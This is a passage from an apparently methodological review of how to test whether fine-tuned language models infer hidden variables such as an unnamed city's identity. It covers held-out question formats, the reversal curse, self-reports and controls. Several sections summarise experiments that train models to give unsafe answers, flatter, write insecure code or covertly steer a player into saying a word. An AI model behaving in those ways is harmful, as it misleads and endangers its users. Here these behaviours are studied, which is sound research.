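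A model can also merge two features into one rule. For example, the rule "label 1 only if the main verb ends in '-ing' and the sentence contains 'the'" fits both training sentences about the guests and labels both test sentences 0. The linguistic bias score would be zero, as it would be for random guessing. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of test sentence distinguishes the merged rule from guessing.

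### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

The test distinguishes only between rules the experimenter had in mind. In the example about the guests, a third rule, "the last word ends in '-ing'", labels all four sentences as the grammatical rule does. A model that used it would get a perfect score without finding the main verb. Warstadt and colleagues' varied templates exclude this rule, but no finite set of templates excludes every alternative rule. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own tasks, which compare two candidate rules although the number of possible rules could be unlimited.

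A model that resists one planted shortcut may not resist another. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that cues related to web search, planted unevenly in factual training questions, later made agents search needlessly on mathematics problems, but cues related to code, planted just as unevenly in mathematics problems, had almost no such effect on factual questions.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find shortcuts without specifying them in advance. The method assumes that each example's effect on the weights is the sum of a part due to the shortcut and a part due to everything else. If that assumption fails, the method could miss the shortcut.

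### Preference or ease

A model may follow the surface feature only because it is easier to extract. Control tasks do not show whether this is the reason, since two features can both be learnable even when one is much harder to extract.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how hard a feature is to extract by the number of bits needed to transmit its labels to someone who has the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately takes few bits. In one test with sequences of numbers, the surface feature was whether the number 2 occurred. When the intended feature was whether 1 occurred, which takes about as few bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the surface feature. The network still failed with a large share of contradicting examples when the intended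 feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which takes about a thousand times as many bits.

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 pairs of intended and surface features in English sentences. The easier the intended feature was relative to the surface one, the fewer counterexamples to the surface feature the model needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). Both models could learn every intended feature almost perfectly on its own. When the intended feature was easier, the models used it even if nothing in training contradicted the surface feature.

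These correlations do not establish that ease causes the preference. An experiment in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closer because it changed the ease directly. Splitting text into characters instead of whole words made it harder for the network to tell which of two invented languages it was reading, and what it learned in one transferred better to the other.

If the feature a model follows depends largely on how easy each feature is to extract, a model that follows the surface feature may still represent the abstract one, and a model that follows the abstract feature may do so only because the surface feature was hard to extract. To rule out the second possibility, an experimenter should choose a surface feature that is at least as easy to extract as the abstract one. This is difficult to check for latent variables. Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could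 find a feature in a single sentence, but no single document about City 50337 contains enough information to identify Paris.

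## Questions in formats the training never used

Researchers who train a model on thousands of distances from an unnamed city cannot easily balance one rule against another in the training data, but they can change the kind of question they ask afterward. A held-out format is a kind of question that never occurs in the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on distances and directions, held-out formats include a question about food and a request for a short story set in City 50337.

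Some new questions are much closer to the training data than others. The table orders them by distance from it, because each step away rules out a different shortcut.

| Distance from training | Example | Shortcut it excludes | Shortcut that could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | The distance to Sydney, in a phrasing absent from training | A link from the exact wording to the answer | A stored table |
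| New input | The distance to Melbourne, a city absent from training | Looking up the exact entry in a table | Copying the most similar entry |
| Inverse question | Which city code belongs to Paris? | Links that run only from the code to an answer | A second link, stored separately |
| One more fact | A common food in City 50337 | A table of distances, however complete | A separate association between the code and French things |
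| Another domain | A short story set in City 50337 | Any rule tied to geography questions | A general shift in style |

A reworded prompt or a new input doesn't change the kind of question, so neither is strictly a held-out format. They are still worth testing first, because a model that fails them may not have learned the training task at all. The questions in the table are not in order of difficulty. A model can do badly on a new input but well on a question that needs an extra fact, as happened in the Locations task.

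### From distances to food

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the Locations task ten times, each time with a single pass through 25,225 examples. They then asked for distances between the hidden city and cities that were absent from the training data but, like the training cities, at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The answers were off by 283 kilometres on average.

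A stored table could do about as well. If 500 known cities were scattered at random over the world's land, a new place would typically be 250 to 300 kilometres from the nearest one. A model that copied that city's figure would be wrong by at most that distance, apart from the added noise.

The errors were larger for cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one. This is hard to reconcile with latent inference, because a model that treats City 50337 as Paris should be able to give the distance from Paris to London. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing distances outside the range they had seen in training. If so, the models gave large numbers out of habit, despite whatever they had learned about the location.

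The food question is more informative. It offered five dishes, for instance boeuf bourguignon, Beef Wellington and others from nearby countries. The models gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. The researchers used only dishes that GPT-3.5 could match to their countries, so that a wrong answer would not simply reflect ignorance of food.

They also took the options from the countries around Belgium, which include France. When the options were instead France and the countries closest to it, even a model without the training tended to pick France because it was in the middle.

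Distance tables don't list dishes such as boeuf bourguignon, and a model that always chose the same dish would not score well on all five hidden cities, because they are in five different countries. But knowing only the country would be enough to answer correctly, and because the question lists the right dish, a weak link between the code and French things might tip the choice. In five runs, GPT-4 did much better on the questions about the hidden cities, and its error on distant cities fell to about 180 kilometres.

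### Combining functions

The Functions task used 96,000 examples per run to teach 19 functions to GPT-3.5. Half were questions about the output of one function at one input, so each combination of function and input appeared about 13 times. Because training covered every input from −99 to 98, a held-back prompt is new only in its wording, and the model could answer it from a stored table. New inputs have to come from outside that range, and the researchers tested numbers as far out as 199 in either direction.

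Another test used combinations of functions that the training data had never combined. The models beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when the output of one function became the input of another, and by 20 points when they had to add or subtract two outputs. These results are weaker evidence because the models had trained on both formats with eight other functions.

A model could also pass both tests using a complete table of each function's values, because the test inputs ran only from −15 to 14. It could look up f(5) and g(8) and add them, or find that f(5) is 8 and then look up g(8), without knowing the rule behind either function. These tests are therefore better evidence that a model can combine two things it learned separately than that it has learned what the functions are.

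### The reversal problem

An inverse question gives the model the original answer and asks for something from the original question. Language models are very bad at this when trained on plain facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".

| Order in training | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question reversed |
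|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, models given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, and neither did adding facts about other celebrities in both orders. So a model can handle rewording and still fail the reversed question completely, though it can easily answer that question when the fact is in the prompt.

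The obstacle seems to be the order of the words rather than the meaning of the relation. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy under the best training conditions, even though no text had said that B was A's son. In this question and its answer, A still comes before B, as it did in training. When the order was reversed, accuracy dropped substantially. Models that do not generate text from left to right did not have this problem.

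The answer format also affects scores. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the celebrity experiment with six chat models. After name-first training, the models scored at most 4% when they had to supply the name, but 65% to 78% when they could choose it from four options. When the names are listed, a model can work in the trained direction, recalling what it learned about each person and picking the match.

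Word co-occurrence cannot fully explain the multiple-choice result. Names and descriptions also appeared together in the description-first training documents, but after that training the same models scored only 22% to 31% on multiple choice, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The Locations task included an inverse question, "Which of the following places is in France?", with the five codes as options. A model could consider each code in turn and choose the one it associates with France, so a correct answer does not show that it can produce the code when given only the country.

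### Why functions may escape it

The models in *Connecting the Dots* could also invert functions. A typical question gave −76 as the output of a function with the made-up name "qwyxbb" and asked for a possible input. In training, the models had only gone from inputs to outputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse might not apply because the functions are simple rules rather than arbitrary pairings of new names, and because the model had already learned how to invert a function in pretraining.

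The question also still contains the function's name. If the model has learned that "qwyxbb" subtracts 1, it can recall the rule from the name, which is the trained direction, and then reverse only the arithmetic by adding 1 to −76. A true reversal would give the rule and ask for the name, and the researchers asked that question only as multiple choice, with five names as options.

The celebrity experiments suggest that a model that had only stored pairs of inputs and outputs could not read them backwards, so success at inversion is evidence that a model has learned the rule. The evidence is strongest in a second version of the task, which has 20 functions that add or subtract constants as large as 883, and inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. It uses the same number of examples as before, or about 0.6 for each combination of function and input, so more than half of the combinations would never have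 occurred in training. The models could still invert functions such as x + 883. Copying from a neighbouring entry would usually give a near miss, and the test required an exact answer.

Some functions are much easier to invert than others. If a function gives the remainder after division by 2, any odd number is a valid input for an output of 1, so half of random guesses would be right. Some statements have no inverse question because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, exchanging the two sides of a statement does not always produce one that follows from it. For example, "City 50337 is in France" does not imply "The city in France is City 50337."

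### Reading a failure, and a success

Models fail to reverse even facts that their training data stated outright, so failure on a strict reversal is weak evidence against latent inference. A useful comparison would be a second model fine-tuned on the plain statement that City 50337 is Paris. If that model cannot produce the code when asked about Paris, the same failure in a model trained on distances has no bearing on whether it inferred the city.

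A model can also fail because fine-tuning has made it worse at answering other kinds of question. Models fine-tuned on the Parity Learning task, in which every answer was 0 or 1, became worse at other tasks. For several of the tests, Treutlein and colleagues therefore added a few worked examples of the new task to the prompt, using variables unrelated to the hidden ones. This restored some of the lost ability without revealing the answers.

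Success on a reversal test can also mislead. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that train a model to fill in a hidden part of a sentence. On a simple artificial dataset, two such methods raised reversal accuracy to 100% and 99.5%. Accuracy fell to zero when the model never had to predict the entity that came first in the original fact. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell whether a step from one fact's representation to another led to its reverse or to some other fact.

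The models seem to have stored two separate entries, which would be a collection of links rather than a single conclusion that all the answers depend on. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and a linear classifier could have missed a more complicated connection between the two entries.

### What makes training carry over

A model's ability to build on something it knows may depend on how it stores that knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned an animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then fine-tuned models on pairs of places and animals, such as Paris and the crab, without mentioning continents. The continent was a latent variable, and they tested whether the models would also assign the crab to Munich.

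The researchers did the same with 70 relations and 11 models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the relevant property, such as the continent, from the model's activations. Across the relations, this score correlated with accuracy on the held-out items at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to state the property was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier also helped predict mistakes. Its top three guesses accounted for 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

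So a model may be able to state a fact and still not use it when learning something new, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting a failure. But the correlation doesn't prove that the form of storage causes the transfer. Success on this test also has a simpler explanation. If the model represents European places similarly, it can give Munich the label of the most similar place in training, much as it could reuse Sydney's distance for Melbourne.

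Transfer to another domain can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate on the training subject and p_out the rate on the other subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α were 0 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would do so on about 69% of repair questions.

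For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted different models and most training settings. A line fitted to four models also helped predict the fifth, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers (1 is perfect prediction). Experimenters comparing transfer after two kinds of training should therefore make sure that the models learned the training task equally well. Otherwise, more transfer may only mean that one model learned the training behaviour more strongly.

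Transfer can depend on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers of the models, the slope β from medicine to repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Flattery transferred almost completely in both cases. These results measure how far a behaviour spreads, but they don't distinguish an inferred character from a general shift in style, which could spread in the same way.

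A small experiment with sports teams illustrates why relying on transfer alone is risky. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South. Each dataset had just under 100 examples. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, as if each had inferred a fan's politics from the team.

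Both fine-tuned models changed their political answers. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 almost every time, while both fine-tuned models sometimes answered 1. But the two models shifted in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, some explanations were incoherent or contradicted the rating. The training may have taught the models to express opinions of any kind, or made their answers noisier.

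If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its lower ratings for gay marriage could easily have looked like an inference about Southern politics. That explanation is much less plausible because the coastal model's ratings also fell, even though it was trained on the opposite kind of team. An experiment on transfer to another domain needs at least two training sets with different hidden values, and the models' answers have to differ in the direction those values predict.

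### Reasoning when the question comes

All of these tests can go wrong if the model makes the inference only when it is asked the question. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then rewarded correct answers to train it to search its memory in long written reasoning. This helped most when the model could chain facts together. For example, one training document might state that dogs are mammals and another that mammals are warm-blooded, and the model had to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. The actual documents used invented words instead of real ones. On such questions the model did about as well as one with all the documents in its prompt.

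Strict reversals remained hard, but reasoning helped there too. Without it, the model failed even with 16 attempts. One question it answered correctly with reasoning asked for the name of a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model listed fictional celebrities one after another, recalled what each was known for and rejected those who did not fit. Every recall ran in the trained direction, from name to description. This method works only if the right name comes up, so Chaudhry and colleagues had added training examples in which the model had to produce random names from the dataset.

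A model that had only a stored table of distances could use reasoning in a similar way, working out the city from the table and then naming a French dish. It would answer the food question correctly, even though nothing in training had connected the code with Paris. This is not latent inference as defined here, because the model reaches the conclusion only after training. The difference may hardly matter to a developer worried about a dangerous fact, since the model arrives at the fact either way. But a model that needs to work out the answer may fail when it has to reply immediately.

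Treutlein and colleagues required immediate answers, often a single letter, but a model might still combine remembered documents without writing anything down. GPT-3.5's failure on Locations with the documents in its prompt counts against this, but may not apply to more capable models. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on this test, though still worse than the fine-tuned models. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would need the same test, because if the model can identify Paris from the prompt without written reasoning, a correct answer after fine-tuning no longer shows whether the inference took place during training or while answering.

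The problem is smaller when it takes many documents to determine the hidden value. Three remembered distances can be enough for a model to find Paris, but it would have to combine more than a hundred remembered coin flips to reliably tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

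## Asking the model to state the hidden variable

A model can use the identity of City 50337 to answer questions about food or distances without stating it. A reflection question asks for the identity directly. In the Locations task, the question was "What city encodes to City 50337?", which fits the standing instruction about a GPS company and its codes.

This test is demanding because every correct answer in the training data was a distance or a compass direction. Fine-tuning trained the model to give such answers when it saw the code, but never rewarded it for producing the word "Paris". If the word becomes more likely anyway, that has to be a side effect of learning something else.

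### Free answers and multiple choice

*Connecting the Dots* reports that GPT-3.5 gave the right city 56% of the time on average when it had to supply the name itself. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and left out refusals. But each run had only five questions, one for each hidden city, so the average could combine codes the model almost always got right with others it almost always got wrong.

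A model answering freely is unlikely to name the right city by chance, since it could name any of thousands. It is more likely to be right just because the hidden city is famous and models may tend to guess famous cities. Multiple choice lets the experimenter choose the alternatives, but including the right name in the list can make the question much easier, as it did in the celebrity experiments.

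What a correct choice shows depends on the wrong options. The researchers used four sets.

| Wrong options when the answer is Paris | Shortcut they exclude | Shortcut that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The other hidden cities: São Paulo, Tokyo, New York, Lagos | Always choosing the same favourite | Knowing only the continent |
| Very populous cities: Shanghai, Kinshasa, Lagos, Istanbul | Choosing the largest city | Knowing only the continent |
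| Nearby capitals: Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin, London | Knowing only the continent | Knowing only the country |
| Large French cities: Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse, Nice | Knowing only the country | Choosing the most famous option |

The fine-tuned models could pick out the right city even from cities in the same country. But a model could choose Paris without being able to tell it from Lyon, because Paris is the obvious guess from a list of French cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore gave the same questions to the model before fine-tuning, to measure how strongly it already preferred the right option. They also mention that the fine-tuned model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Their evidence that the models had identified a city, and not just a region with one famous city in it, is weaker than it would seem from the 56% alone.

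### Near misses

No function has that level of fame, and a wrong definition can be informative. The free question asked for a definition in Python, and the researchers ran the model's code on a range of inputs, so any equivalent expression counted as correct. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with affine functions, which multiply the input and then add a constant, such as 3x + 2 and −5x + 3.

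The models also failed oddly on some simple functions. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not state which number. Identifying the operation as addition would be enough for full credit on one of the multiple-choice questions, which asked only for the type of function, such as addition or integer division.

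The most convincing definitions came from the version of the task with large constants. Models could write out functions such as x + 883, whereas a random guess at a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 would be right about once in 2,000 tries. A bias towards one particular answer can't explain that. However, a model that had memorised many input-output pairs might still work out the constant when asked, because one pair is enough once it is clear that the function adds a constant.

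In Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values of the hidden variables an average probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing. The score was about the same whether the question was in Python or in ordinary English. The Python question is closer to the training task than it looks, because dividing a single 0 or 1 by 2 leaves that same number as the remainder, so printing one variable is equivalent to the training task with only one variable in the sum. The English question is better evidence of latent inference, though the possible answers are still the 0 and 1 that the model produced throughout training.

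Models were worst at stating exact values in the coin task. When asked whether a biased coin's probability was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. An experimenter who tested only one model, trained on 0.8, would have recorded a success. Comparing the models showed that training had affected their answers, though a larger prior preference for 0.8 mostly hid the effect. Models trained on 0.8 preferred that answer more strongly, and the strength of the preference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly.

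### A hidden variable without a name

In all these tasks the question contains a label from training, such as "City 50337". Mixture of Functions has no such label, and nothing in its training data mentions that there are two functions.

The researchers trained 20 GPT-3.5 models, two for each possible pair from a set of five functions. In the reflection question, they listed all five functions and asked which ones could have produced the outputs. Only the exact pair counted as correct, so choosing two functions at random would be right one time in ten. The models had learned the training task almost perfectly. Their answers to the reflection question were poor, but better than the baseline, which was their general tendency to choose each pair.

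Even this weak result matters, because training had no name to attach the answer to. The model had to get from a general question about the task to a property of the whole training set. The question followed a prompt in the training format, with three inputs and their outputs blanked out, which was included because it improved the scores. A model could therefore predict its output for one of those inputs and then search for functions that fit. Since each input had occurred about 45 times with each function, a stored table would be enough for the first step.

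The models could also say how many functions there were. This is weaker evidence, because the right answer was two in every run. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of only about 20%, but a general shift towards the number 2 would also have raised the score. Runs with one or three functions would have tested this.

### Models that describe what they learned to do

The model's own disposition is another hidden variable without a label. If the riskier gamble is chosen in every training example, the hidden variable is a taste for risk, and the reflection question is about the model itself, addressed as "you".

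In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change to a model that makes it describe such a disposition. They trained models to take risks, to write insecure code, and to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first itself. None of the training examples described the behaviour. They trained one version of each model with LoRA adapters in every layer and another with the smallest possible LoRA adapter in a single layer.

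| Trained behaviour | Accurate self-descriptions, all layers | Accurate self-descriptions, best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% |

The questions make the perfect score less impressive. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", to be answered in a single word. Training on risky choices might simply make the word "risk" more likely, whatever the question is about. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations produced most of the same answers, which is consistent with either such a shift or a real change in how the model describes itself. Asking the model what a cautious pensioner prefers would help distinguish the two, because a mere preference for the word should affect that answer as well.

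The game is harder to explain this way, because a player that follows the rules never says "ring" before the other player does. Training could still have made related words such as "wedding" more likely, and made "ring" more likely along with them.

Accurate numerical reports are even harder to explain as a preference for a particular word. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) fine-tuned models on decisions in which each attribute of the options had a particular weight. The models could then report the weights accurately. This requires getting the order and relative size of several weights right, which a model can't do just by making one word more likely.

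### Naming the chatbot behind the behaviour

In the opposite task, a model has already learned what each hidden value would look like and has to say which one fits the evidence. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about three invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross replies only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then put replies in one chatbot's style into the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

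After one or more German replies, the model called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. Without any replies it did so 49% of the time, so the German replies multiplied the odds by at least five. It almost never chose Axolotl. But the test failed for the other two chatbots, and Axolotl-style replies made the name Axolotl less common than it was with no replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed the test for all three chatbots.

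The model succeeded in only one of three cases, and that was with the name it already favoured, so the evidence is weak. In that case, the descriptions also put "Pangolin" next to "German", so German text could bring up the name by association, without any inference about who wrote the replies. Imran and colleagues suggest questions that the model could not answer by association, such as which chatbot would not have written the replies, or whether the model's name is that of an amphibian.

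In a further experiment, the researchers moved the evidence into training by fine-tuning GPT-4o in seven steps on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels, from 30–40% in the first set to over 90% in the last. A model that had been given the descriptions reached an average of 50% vowel words after four steps, while a model without them needed all seven. The descriptions evidently helped the first model learn the behaviour.

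The names are harder to interpret. The model called itself Axolotl increasingly often up to the second step, but the rate then mostly fell. By the sixth step it was lower than before training, even though the model's replies had become much more like Axolotl's. The model may have forgotten the descriptions as training went on. The early rise could also come from a general preference for words that begin with a vowel, as "Axolotl" does. However, "Albatross" also begins with a vowel, and it became less common after the first step.

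### Whether another model could have said the same

A model that describes its own behaviour correctly may be drawing on something inside itself or on general knowledge of how such models behave. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised a control for this called cross-prediction. They fine-tuned one model on facts about its own behaviour, such as the second character of the answer it would give to a certain prompt, and a different model on the same facts about the first. If only the facts in the training data mattered, the two models should predict the first model's answers to new prompts about equally well.

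| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. More data did not remove it either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without any questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

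The advantage disappeared on some questions. When asked to predict whether Llama would give in to a hint or to "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally producing the start of its answer, which would work for one word but not for a story.

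Later work has mostly been less favourable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their answers correlated at 0.04 with their measured behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

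*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do next, even when the outside model was stronger. But models from different families differ in many ways, so the result is open to an objection described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Models may simply be better at predicting models that resemble them, which would give each model an advantage in predicting itself.

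This dispute matters less for City 50337. The distances imply that the city is Paris, so a second model trained on them should also be able to name it, and its success would not be evidence that the first model failed to infer the city. Cross-prediction tests whether a model has special access to itself, which latent inference doesn't require. The question about AI agents in general is more useful because it can show when a model has only become more likely to use certain words.

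### Using without stating, and stating without using

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes for 900 dishes after replacing five ingredients, including garlic and butter, with substitutes. The recipes never mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked, as a control, which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. Adding 20 examples that stated the ban outright did not help.

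The control suggests that the model had largely learned to suppress certain words, regardless of who was cooking. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes before training and 36% afterwards. A model that suppresses "garlic" will have trouble listing garlic as something it avoids, so it can appear to use a rule that it can't state. The score is also low because few dishes call for all five ingredients, so even a perfect answer would usually name fewer.

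Parity Learning, which the researchers also ran on two sizes of Llama 3, is a clearer example of the same gap. The 8B model was better at stating the variables' values, while the 70B model was better at using them, such as deciding which of two words a program would print. If stating a value and using it were the same ability, one model should have been ahead on both. Failing a reflection question is therefore weak evidence against latent inference, particularly when training has discouraged the words the answer requires.

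Conversely, a model can state the right value for the wrong reason. It may guess a famous city, favor 0.8 over 0.7 regardless of which coin it was trained on, or have learned to use the word "risk" more often. Experimenters can detect the first two by asking about other hidden items or training other models on different values. Detecting the third requires asking the model about someone else.

When a model already succeeds on other formats, a correct statement of the hidden variable mainly adds precision. "Paris" is more specific than a French dish, and "x + 883" is more specific than "addition". But the statement doesn't show that the model's other answers depend on the stated value, because the model could have learned the name as one more separate association.

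Wrong statements are useful for testing that dependence. Suppose a model defines x + 5 as x + 2. If it also inverts the function by subtracting 2, the definition and the calculation probably come from the same mistaken value. If it subtracts 5, they come from different values. Treutlein and colleagues could run a similar test with the coins because the models had learned exaggerated biases. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, the models predicted heads with a probability of over 90%. When the researchers rescored the models' stated probabilities against these exaggerated biases instead of the true ones, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so the test did not settle whether the stated probabilities came from the same values as the predictions.

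## Controls that keep the surface and remove the structure

A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret until we know how often it would have done so without learning where the city is. An experimenter can estimate this by asking the trained model about a different code. Before training, they can also remove features from the data that would give the answer away. The option that requires the most compute is to train another model on a matched control, a training set with the same surface statistics as the real one but without the latent structure.

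### Asking about the wrong name

The shuffled-name baseline, the rate of correct answers under the wrong name, is easy to calculate for the 19 functions in the Functions task. Suppose that the model always answers with one of the 19 correct definitions, but that its choice doesn't depend on the name in the question. It might answer "x + 14" every time, or pick at random. If pᵢ is the rate at which it gives definition i, its average score is

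(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₉) / 19 = 1/19 ≈ 5.3%

because the rates add up to 1. The baseline is the average of the same 19 rates, so it is also 1/19, and the model gets no credit for its guesses.

The score and the baseline diverge once the model has learned some of the names. If a share s of its answers are correct and all its wrong answers are definitions of other functions, the baseline is (1 − s)/18, so a score of 60% gives a baseline of 2.2%. Irrelevant answers lower the baseline further. For some random names, such as those that began with "py", GPT-3.5 answered with the kind of text that Python displays for a function object rather than a definition.

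The untrained model is a weak baseline because it usually refuses such questions. Fine-tuning could stop the refusals without teaching the model anything about the functions, and a model that then guessed "x + 14" for every name would do better than the original. A good baseline should differ from the model under test only in the link between the name and the answer. *Connecting the Dots* still uses the untrained model as the baseline for its multiple-choice questions about cities. Refusals are not a problem there, but the comparison would not control for a general shift towards famous cities during fine-tuning.

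The researchers adapted the idea for coins by comparing how often the model called a biased coin biased with how often it called the fair coins biased. GPT-3.5 failed this test, while GPT-4 did very well. In Parity Learning, the obvious baseline of 50% could be misleading because fine-tuned models sometimes gave invalid answers, such as a number when the question required "True" or "False". A model could therefore score below 50% and still do better than its own shuffled-name baseline.

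### Precautions in the training data

A wrong-name test can show that the model connects City 50337 with Paris in particular, but not how it made the connection. Treutlein and colleagues therefore tried to remove shortcuts from the data. They drew new names for every run. They also used only function names that GPT-3.5 splits into exactly three tokens, or pieces of text, so that no name would stand out by its length. To keep countries with many listed cities from dominating the data, they picked each known city by choosing a country at random and taking its largest unused city.

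The random error of up to 200 kilometres prevents exact matches with distances in the pretraining data, but it removes very little of the evidence. Because the errors average out over 500 known cities, an ideal calculation could still place the hidden city to within roughly 10 kilometres. The large-constant version of the Functions task addresses a similar worry about memorised text. The pretraining data probably contains many definitions of x − 1 next to sample values, but few or none of x + 883.

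The rule against known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one creates another clue to its location. Documents about City 50337, the code for Paris, never mention London, Madrid or Rome, while documents about the code for Tokyo can mention all three. Even without any distances or directions, the list of cities that occur with City 50337 would still reveal a gap in the map around Paris. The shuffled-name baseline can't detect a model that uses this gap, because each code has a gap in a different place.

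### The same examples in the prompt

The original GPT-3.5 failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning when given the training documents in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues took this as evidence that the fine-tuned models had learned the hidden values during training rather than working them out while answering.

Too little evidence doesn't explain the failure. The researchers tried up to 200 documents, and 200 coin flips are enough to distinguish a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 95% accuracy. A few dozen parity formulas would normally determine all eight variables, yet GPT-3.5 could not even do the training task with 200 of them in the prompt. For Locations, the researchers chose documents about the code in question and the largest known cities.

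The two conditions used different models, which weakens the comparison. Training on 25,000 questions about distances and directions may improve a model's general ability to work out a place from remembered distances, and the original GPT-3.5 never had that training. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a model on four of the codes and then put the documents about the fifth in its prompt. If that model also failed, the researchers' conclusion would be much better supported. Even then, the argument wouldn't cover the Functions task, where the model combined functions more accurately from examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

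### Building a matched control for the city task

Neither the shuffled-name baseline nor the comparison with the prompt shows what a model would learn from documents that look the same but describe no real place. Such documents can be made from the real ones:

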